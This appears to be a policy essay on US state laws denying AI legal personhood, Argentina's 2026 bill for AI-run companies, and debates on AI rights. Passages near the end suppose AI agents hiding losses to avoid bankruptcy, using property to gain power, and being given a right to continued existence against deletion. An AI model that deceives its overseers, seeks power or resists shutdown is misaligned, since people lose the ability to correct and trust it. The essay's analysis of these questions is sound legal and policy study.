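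A constituent suggested the idea for Utah's law to Walt Brooks, a Republican state representative. Brooks at first thought it silly, then read about personhood online and decided that environmentalists were using it as a "weapon". Campaigners were seeking personhood for the shrinking Great Salt Lake, and a student told a committee that 60 per cent of Utahns in a university survey supported protecting the lake through rights of nature. The bill still passed by 58 to 11 in the House and 19 to 6 in the Senate, and became law in March 2024.

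Tennessee passed the fourth such law in 2026. Tony Rost of the group The Harder Problem still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, and counted at least nine states with a law or a bill. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted twelve by September, including Wisconsin, which Rost omitted. Kentucky is probably the thirteenth, since James (2026) reported a new proposal there two weeks later in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

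| State | Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | HB 1361 | Enacted in April 2023, as a definition of "person" |
| Utah | HB 249 | Enacted in March 2024 |
| Tennessee | Ban on AI personhood | Enacted in 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Ban on AI personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026 but did not become law |
| Ohio | HB 469 | No vote in the full House; likely to lapse at the end of the year |
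| Missouri | HB 1462 (2025), HB 1746 (2026) and a bill copying Utah's | Not enacted |
| Wisconsin | AB 959 | Not enacted |
| South Carolina and Washington | Bills copying Utah's | Not enacted |
| Kentucky | Proposal by a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel | Announced in September 2026, ahead of the 2027 session |

The Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* showed Ohio's bill still in its House committee. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules before its December deadline. Unpassed bills lapse when a new legislature takes office, so sponsors in most of these states will have to reintroduce theirs in 2027.

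### Two texts that legislators copied

Utah's law bars courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature from recognising personhood in eleven categories: AI, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, real property, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects, weather, plants, non-human animals and any other living thing that is not human. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri have the same categories and definitions, according to The Regulatory Review.

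These legislators almost certainly copied Utah's text, because people separately drafting a bill to stop a river from suing might all list water and land but would be unlikely to all add the weather and astronomical objects. Washington's bill also shows how AI could end up in a law about something else, since AI was one entry in the borrowed list. In November 2024, voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later Hunter Abell, a Republican representative, introduced the bill as a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda".

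A newer text deals only with AI. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1462*, from early 2025, would have classed AI systems as "non-sentient entities" for all purposes of state law. Ohio's HB 469 followed in September 2025 with much the same wording. A different Missouri legislator then reintroduced the text as *HB 1746*, and Wisconsin's AB 959 made similar declarations. Missouri's first bill is older than Ohio's, although AI Humanist's *What is a person?* credits Ohio with the first of these bills.

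| | Idaho's law | Utah's law and its copies | Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI, environmental elements, non-human animals and inanimate objects | Eleven categories, including AI | AI systems only |
| Meaning of personhood | Undefined | The rights and duties of an individual or of any other legal person | Any form of legal personhood |
| Consciousness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI systems count as non-sentient |
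| Marriage, property and company office | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI systems barred from all three |

The Missouri and Ohio bills both deny that AI systems have consciousness, self-awareness "or similar traits of living beings". Ohio's bill also seems to contain a remnant of an earlier draft. Strohacker's official *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) notes that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term, and a drafter starting from scratch would have had little reason to define it.

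*Denying Personhood to AI* (2026), by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander, examines every state bill to deny AI systems legal personhood introduced since 2022. They found nearly identical wording in many of the bills, ample evidence of coordination between states and almost no organised opposition. Identical wording alone would be stronger evidence of copying than of coordination, because bills are public and a legislator in Missouri can reuse Utah's without speaking to anyone there.

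This kind of copying is common in American lawmaking. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, and CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, compared 1,804 state and federal AI bills by computer and observed that legislators often borrow and refine one another's language (ACLU and CNTR 2026). The copies can differ in important ways. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes chatbot bills in six states that follow the structure of an Oregon bill, but all but one exempt chatbots housed within another service.

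### Accountability

Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican sponsor of Ohio's bill, wants to prevent people from escaping blame by saying that "the AI did it" (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). The bill's ban on marrying a chatbot attracted ridicule, but Claggett told the Ohio House that the bill was more about AI in financial and legal decisions. Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*).

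Suppose a farmer in Ohio uses an AI system to run a grain dryer, and it starts a fire that destroys a neighbour's barn. Under HB 469 the neighbour could not sue the AI system, and several rules would decide who pays:

- The farmer is responsible for the harm as the system's user or owner, and may be negligent if an owner's oversight was poor.
- The developer or manufacturer may be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the fire. Calling the system "aligned" does not by itself reduce its liability.
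- A parent company is liable only if the neighbour proves something more, for example that it deliberately left a subsidiary without enough money to pay for damages.

Most of the bill resembles existing law on defective products and on companies that use subsidiaries to avoid liability. Its ban on personhood adds little, because AI systems already lack legal personhood and nobody can sue them. California addressed the same concern more directly. Defendants there can no longer argue in civil cases that an AI system acted autonomously, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025).

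Sponsors can reply that California's rule would not stop a later court or legislature from making AI systems legal persons, which Brakel expects companies would use to avoid liability. Kalantry adds that victims would do better to sue the developer, which has far more assets than any fund it would set aside for its AI system. Kalantry also says that courts seldom make a company's owners pay its debts.

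Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whom AI Frontiers cites, draw the opposite conclusion from the same concern and argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts. An AI agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these might deter it from breaking the law, whether or not it could feel anything. This might help when an agent does harm that no human intended and no court can trace to anyone's negligence. But as Brakel objects, nobody knows whether a fine or the threat of being switched off would affect an AI system as punishment affects people. An agent with property could also use it to gain power. For now, the argument supports doing research more than it supports granting personhood.

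### Religion, children and human uniqueness

Claggett also gives a religious reason, the doctrine that only human beings are made in God's image, and told reporters that a donkey able to speak would still not be human. Nichols wrote to Kalantry that natural rights come from human dignity and "the Creator—not algorithms". Ehrett (2026) connects this belief to a legal worry in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a paper for the Institute for Family Studies. Because courts reason by analogy and corporations already have some of the rights of persons, judges could extend similar rights to AI systems step by step. This worry best explains why legislators would act before anyone has won such a case.

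Some support for denying AI personhood is secular. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) opposes AI personhood from the left, arguing that the rich already use corporate personhood to avoid accountability. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, testified for Ohio's bill, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025).

Denying AI consciousness in state law seems unlikely to protect children from unhealthy attachments to chatbots, though some sponsors hope it will. A lonely teenager becomes attached because of how the chatbot talks, which a legal definition does not change. Rules on what chatbots may say to children would address the problem more directly.

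Liebman and Kalantry both accuse the sponsors of inconsistency. Brooks told the Utah Senate committee that the bill identified personhood as being human, "and that's it", yet Utah treats corporations as persons. Kalantry, who interviewed Brooks, found that the sponsors in effect used human genetics as the test. That test would include embryos and exclude AI systems, but it cannot explain why companies are persons. Kalantry agrees that today's AI systems should not be persons, but on the grounds that they lack interests of their own and that personhood could do harm. The criticism defeats the claim that only humans can be persons, but not the argument from accountability, since a legislature may reasonably decide that treating companies as persons is useful and treating AI systems as persons would not be.

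### Consciousness by statute

The declaration that AI systems are not sentient is harder to defend than the ban on personhood. Philosophers writing in News From The States point out that the law stops people from marrying animals without making the factual claim that animals have no feelings. They contrast Ohio's bill with the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law that many states have adopted. The comparison is good because that act requires doctors to follow accepted medical standards, which can change as knowledge improves, and Ohio's bill has no similar provision.

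Experts disagree about whether AI systems could become conscious. In a survey cited by The Regulatory Review, 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade, though the article accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness. If HB 469's declaration that AI systems are nonsentient is only meant to direct Ohio's courts, and not to make a scientific claim, as its sponsors could argue, then it is unnecessary, because the bill's ban on personhood already directs the courts on how to treat AI systems.

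Declaring AI systems non-sentient by law could also do harm. Animals are not legal persons, but cruelty laws protect them because they can suffer. If an AI system ever turned out to be able to suffer, a state could similarly restrict how people treat it without giving it the right to own property or vote. The laws in Idaho and Utah would probably leave room for this, but a statute that classes every AI system as non-sentient would remove the reason for such protection.

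Critics also warn that the laws will lock in decisions that people later regret. None of the laws has a sunset clause, which would make a law expire unless the legislature renewed it. The Regulatory Review proposes a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. It cites the example of Britain, where a standing committee advises Parliament on animal sentience.

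These laws carry some risk of lock-in, but less than critics suggest. A simple majority can repeal an ordinary state law, and even Utah's law, which bars the state's own legislature from granting AI systems personhood, cannot bind a later legislature. The laws mainly constrain judges, who might otherwise have recognised an AI system's rights in a particular case. Sponsors would give up little by adding a sunset clause, because it would keep the ban in place while requiring later legislators to reconsider it.

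### Polls and the court challenge

Opposition to AI personhood is popular. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool controlled by humans, while 11 per cent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. This result helps explain why Oklahoma's House passed its bill almost unanimously. It does not show that voters want a permanent ban or a statute on consciousness, because the reported question covered neither. Popularity does not explain the clauses on nature in Utah's law, given the survey on the Great Salt Lake.

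The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, challenged Utah's law in January 2025, arguing that the law breached the state constitution, including the separation of powers between legislature and courts. Liebman reports that a trial judge dismissed the case that May because it was not one the court could decide, so the judge did not rule on whether the law is constitutional. The Regulatory Review later called the case pending, which would be correct only if the dismissal was appealed.

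### Copying between states and between countries

Legislators copied these laws because the text was available, easy to adopt and in line with the views of colleagues elsewhere. All four states that enacted laws had Republican majorities, which fits imitation among political peers, although Camuel's proposal in Kentucky suggests that the imitation may not stay within one party. Some other explanations of why governments copy each other fit poorly. AI systems had no rights for Idaho to take away, so its law produced no results for Utah to learn from. No state offered another a reward for passing a law, and none stood to lose investment by waiting.

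US states can copy each other's laws more easily than countries can. State legislators share a language, national parties and similar legal systems, so Missouri can copy Utah's list into a bill almost unchanged. States also work under a federal government that could override them, and the Trump administration has tried to stop them from regulating AI. The American record shows that a short ban can spread quickly among similar legislatures, but it is poor evidence that Brazil or Japan would adopt one.

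Rights of nature spread between countries with the help of activists who advised foreign drafters and judges who cited foreign laws. Neither is known to have happened with the US state exclusion laws, and no national law outside the United States is known to contain a similar ban. Alexander and colleagues note that since the European Parliament dropped its idea of "electronic persons", official documents have instead contained warnings against treating AI as human. Baeyaert, who also examines Europe's retreat from the idea, proposes limited legal recognition for AI that would leave final liability with people. The closest international text is UNESCO's non-binding advice against legal personality for AI systems.

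Many governments may see no need to ban AI legal personhood because their existing law already has the same effect. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents in several countries with an AI system named as the inventor. Courts in the United States, Australia and Britain ruled against him because their patent laws require a human inventor. In 2025 an American appeals court held that an AI system cannot be the author of a copyrighted work. The judges in these cases interpreted statutes that predate modern AI and did not need a law specifically excluding AI systems. A legislature that wanted a different result would have to change the law, as Argentina's government has proposed to do for companies run by AI.

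## Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would let companies operate through AI agents without employing anyone. The bill would replace the country's general company law, in force since 1972. It gives legal personality to these companies, not to the AI systems that run them, so it grants AI no rights. If it passes, other countries will have to decide how to treat foreign companies run day to day by software, and some may copy the law to attract the same investors. As of early December 2026, the Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill.

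### What an automated company could do

Article 14 of the *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), the government's draft from May, defines an "automated company". A company of any type qualifies if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff for its ordinary operations. It would have to declare this in its articles of association and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. It could own property, sign contracts and go to court like any other company. Its AI agent might, for example, rent computing power, sell translations to publishers and set the prices, while the income goes into the company's bank account.

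The draft still requires people. One or more persons must found the company and contribute to it. Its administrators must be humans or legal persons such as other companies, and a company that serves as administrator must appoint a human to do the job. Article 102 lets administrators leave decisions to AI, but they remain liable and must configure and supervise the system. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reported that AI agents could own a company without any shareholders, which seems to conflict with the draft's first article. According to El Cronista, existing Argentine law has no concept of a company without people behind it, either directly or through other companies, so the draft changes much less on this point than the government's talk of "non-human" companies suggests.

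The bill would also create a legal form for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that put their rules into software, usually on a blockchain, and often let members vote with digital tokens. The software could make a DAO's decisions and distribute its profits automatically. But each DAO would need a human legal representative and would have to link every member's stake to an identified owner.

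### Who would answer for its debts

| Who | What they would owe under the May draft |
|---|---|
| The automated company | Damages for harm its AI systems do, up to the value of its assets |
| Its shareholders | Normally only the money they promised to invest |
| Its administrators | Damages for harm they cause by breaking their duties, deliberately or through carelessness |
| A DAO's legal representative | Damages for deliberate harm, abuse of powers, or breach of the law, the DAO's rules or its instructions |
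| A DAO's promoter, who sets it up | The debts of setting it up, without limit, until the DAO is on the register and takes them over |

If an automated company's delivery drone injures a cyclist, the company has to pay, but it may have little more than a rented server account. Founders can set its capital as low as they like, and Article 14 does not require insurance. The cyclist could sue the administrator, but would have to prove careless supervision, which is difficult if nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. A court could also make the shareholders pay if they had used the company to break the law or to defeat other people's rights. Under the draft, judges are to use that power sparingly.

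The draft therefore makes it easy to find someone to sue, but does not ensure that they can pay. Ordinary companies already have this problem, but it may be worse with automated ones, because founders could cheaply set up hundreds of them, all run by the same AI model.

### Why this is not personhood for AI

In the translation example, the company owns the income. Its shareholders could replace the AI model with a rival's product at any time, and the company, its contracts and its debts would continue. The old model could not sue to keep its job or prevent its deletion.

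Alexander and Simon point out that a state can already shut down a company run by AI by using its power to dissolve companies. Argentina's bill probably does not conflict with UNESCO's advice against giving AI systems legal personality, because the bill makes only the company a legal person.

### Milei and his critics

President Javier Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, one of the first great limited companies. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", referring to the colonial city the company built on Jayakarta's ruins. His main legal objection was that companies need a clearly accountable human, because nobody can send an AI system to prison. The Next Web reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft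 AI, agreed with Harari and saw no more reason to give legal standing to an AI agent than to a laptop.

Milei answered on 18 June in Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that a company gathers assets and obligations in one place, so people harmed by AI would have something to claim against, and that this matters more if AI-run firms are riskier than others. He also found a contradiction in Harari's case. Harari had said that an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for it would be like death, and Milei concluded that it would obey the law more carefully than a human executive. He attributed the Dutch East India Company's abuses to powers that a state had given it, such as commanding troops and making treaties.

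Milei is right about the Dutch company, since an Argentine automated company would have no army. The argument about assets is weaker, because victims can already usually sue the person or business that used the AI system, who may have far more money than a new company with limited liability. The argument would support requiring automated companies to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance, but Article 14 requires neither.

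Fear of bankruptcy does not guarantee good behaviour either. A manager desperate to save a failing firm may hide losses or gamble with the remaining money, and an AI agent could do the same. It is also unclear why an AI system would care whether one company survives if copies of the system run many others. But Harari's complaint about accountability applies better to a company with no human administrator than to the one in the May draft, because administrators who break the law can still go to prison.

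### From the June hearing to the August retreat

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before the Senate's committee on general legislation on 24 June. He said he saw no reason to think that companies run by AI would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Objections concerned liability, state supervision, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The bill then stalled until the governing party revived the committee debate on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

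On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. The May draft already required human or corporate administrators, and a human representative for every DAO, although iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) called the announcement a radical change and said the original bill had no such requirement. Bullrich's remarks also left open how much would change. She promised responsible "physical" people at one point, but at another said the administrator could be a company, provided it was competent to control automated systems. Only the competence requirement would clearly add to the draft.

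El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the government decided to amend the bill after weeks of objections, mainly by changing the provisions on automated companies. A vote was possible from the second week of September but does not appear to have taken place, and the amendment's final wording has not been confirmed. A separate bill, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, and has "human responsibility" in its title. The dispute within Congress is therefore partly about the terms on which to allow such companies.

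### How competition could spread the law

The government hopes to attract technology investors by leaving AI unregulated, offering the new company forms and charging low corporate tax. Founders can register a company in Argentina without moving there. If other countries accept these companies and founders like the terms, Argentina gains fees, taxes and legal work. Governments that lose this business then have a reason to offer something similar, as Simmons and Elkins found when countries competed for foreign investment.

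Wyoming's history suggests that the spread of a new type of company depends on recognition by other authorities. In 1977 the state created the first American limited liability company (LLC), which protects its owners from the firm's debts. Only Florida followed in the next decade, because nobody knew whether the federal government would tax an LLC as a corporation. In 1988 the tax authority ruled that it would not, and by 1997 every state had an LLC law.

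In 2021 Wyoming let DAOs register as LLCs, including ones that an algorithm manages. Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022 and Utah in 2023. The Marshall Islands, which already earned money by registering foreign ships, began registering DAOs from anywhere in the world in 2022. Founders had good reason to register, because American courts may treat the members of an unregistered DAO as partners who are personally liable for its debts. In 2023 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed on that basis against people who held tokens in bZx, a DAO that had lost its users' money to a hacker.

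These laws are evidence that small jurisdictions will offer new legal forms and that similar places will copy them. They are weaker evidence that larger countries will follow, since no major economy has adopted a comparable law. Registration gives a DAO little protection from other regulators. In July 2021, American CryptoFed became the first DAO to register in Wyoming, and in November 2022 the federal securities regulator began proceedings to stop it from selling its tokens to the public.

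Utah and Tennessee have since passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood, and legislators there evidently saw no conflict between this and letting software manage a company.

Competition between governments may also make such companies harder to control. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, recounts an earlier debate. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that an autonomous system could already run an American LLC, because the law did not expressly require a human. Lynn LoPucki replied in 2017 that people would use such companies to escape responsibility and commit crimes. LoPucki also warned that a company can move its registration, so a government that tightens its rules may lose the company to a more permissive government. Rules that make companies disclose their owners have since partly addressed this concern, but only where governments enforce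 them.

### A contract with a customer abroad

In most countries, whether a company legally exists depends on the law of the place where it was formed. Argentina's draft follows this rule for foreign companies, but requires those that regularly do business in Argentina to register a branch. Courts sometimes accept foreign legal persons that their own law would never create. In 1991 the English Court of Appeal let a ruined Hindu temple sue for the return of a stolen bronze statue, because the temple was a legal person in India.

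Some American states, including Utah, ban AI personhood. No country is known to have a similar ban, so Utah offers the best real test. Suppose an Argentine automated company agrees to run a Utah ski resort's booking system. The company's AI agent negotiates the terms, and no human at the company reads them.

The other party to the contract is the company, which is a legal person under Argentine law. Utah's ban covers AI systems but not companies that use them, so a judge could enforce the contract without treating the AI as a person. The lack of human review should not matter. A Utah statute lets software make binding contracts, and the company would be responsible for its agent, as it would be under UNCITRAL's model law.

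Suppose the system books every room twice for Christmas week and the resort loses $400,000. The resort sues in Utah and wins, but the company has only $3,000 in the bank. The resort would have to ask an Argentine court to enforce the judgment, then try to prove that the administrator was careless or that the shareholders had abused the company form. The difficulty here comes from limited liability, not from the ban on AI personhood. A cautious resort would demand a deposit, insurance or a guarantee from a richer parent company before signing.

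Recognition would be less certain if Argentina removed the human or corporate administrator. The resort's lawyers could then argue that recognizing the company would in effect mean recognizing an AI system as a person. Countries can also refuse to apply foreign law that violates their basic public policy.

Some countries decide how to treat a foreign company by where its managers actually work. In 2008 Germany's highest civil court treated a Swiss company managed from Germany as a partnership, which can make the owners personally liable. An Argentine automated company whose only administrator lived in Berlin might be treated the same way. Banks are another obstacle, since money-laundering rules require them to identify a customer's owners, and they can refuse to open an account. Argentina can create these companies on its own, but they will be of little use abroad without foreign banks and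 customers.

### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament had considered giving legal status to machines themselves. In February 2017 it voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution on robots prepared by Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways to compensate people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option, for the distant future, was to make the most advanced robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

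In May of that year, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, opposed the idea. It feared that manufacturers would take less care if their robots were liable instead. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against it. They argued that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that a robot could not have the legal status of a company because companies have humans behind them. The second objection does not apply to the Argentine draft, which keeps humans behind the company.

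The Parliament's resolution could not become law by itself, because only the Commission can propose most EU legislation, and it never proposed electronic personhood. An expert group advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that existing people and companies could bear the liability, and the Parliament rejected electronic personhood in 2020. The EU instead extended its rules on defective products to software, including AI, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a victim can claim compensation from the manufacturer, which is more likely than a robot to be able to pay.

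### Proposals for rights that cross borders

Brensing, who leads the AGI Rights Project, proposes limited legal personhood for advanced AI through company law. An AI system would act through an operating company with a restricted purpose, owned by a human-controlled holding company that could end the arrangement. Brensing considers this a sensible precaution because nobody knows whether future AI systems will be conscious, and the scheme works either way. A pilot using limited companies in the EU is under development.

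EU countries generally have to recognise companies formed in other member states, so Brensing's scheme could cross borders within the EU without a treaty. But this recognition would apply to the companies, not the AI system, and the human owners could take away any rights the system gained. If the system could suffer, the scheme would protect it only as far as the owners chose.

Alexander and Simon say that if a future AI system could feel and govern itself, a state might have to grant it stronger rights by recognising it as a natural person, the status human beings have, with a right to continued existence. They do not think today's systems qualify, and they do not recommend building ones that would. They argue that American law would still allow an off-switch for such a system. A government could suspend a dangerous system and save its data, subject to regular reviews, much as it can quarantine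 a person, but permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

Such rights would be difficult to protect across borders. The UN covenant on civil and political rights gives everyone the right to recognition "everywhere as a person before the law", but its drafters had humans in mind, and a state could deny that it covers software. An AI system that was a person in one country could therefore become property when someone copied it to a server in another. Alexander and Simon analyse American law and do not solve this problem.

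In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed avoiding the question with a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. The United Foundation for AI Rights, which wants to protect AI systems from deletion and forced obedience, is tiny. Its co-founder Michael Samadi said in 2025 that three humans and seven AI systems led it. Opponents of AI rights are better known. Alexander and Simon list Harari, Suleyman and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark among those who fear that rights would make dangerous systems harder to switch off.

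No state appears to have proposed a treaty on the rights of AI systems. Argentina has gone further than most governments in accommodating companies run by AI, but it has asked other countries only to do business with those companies.
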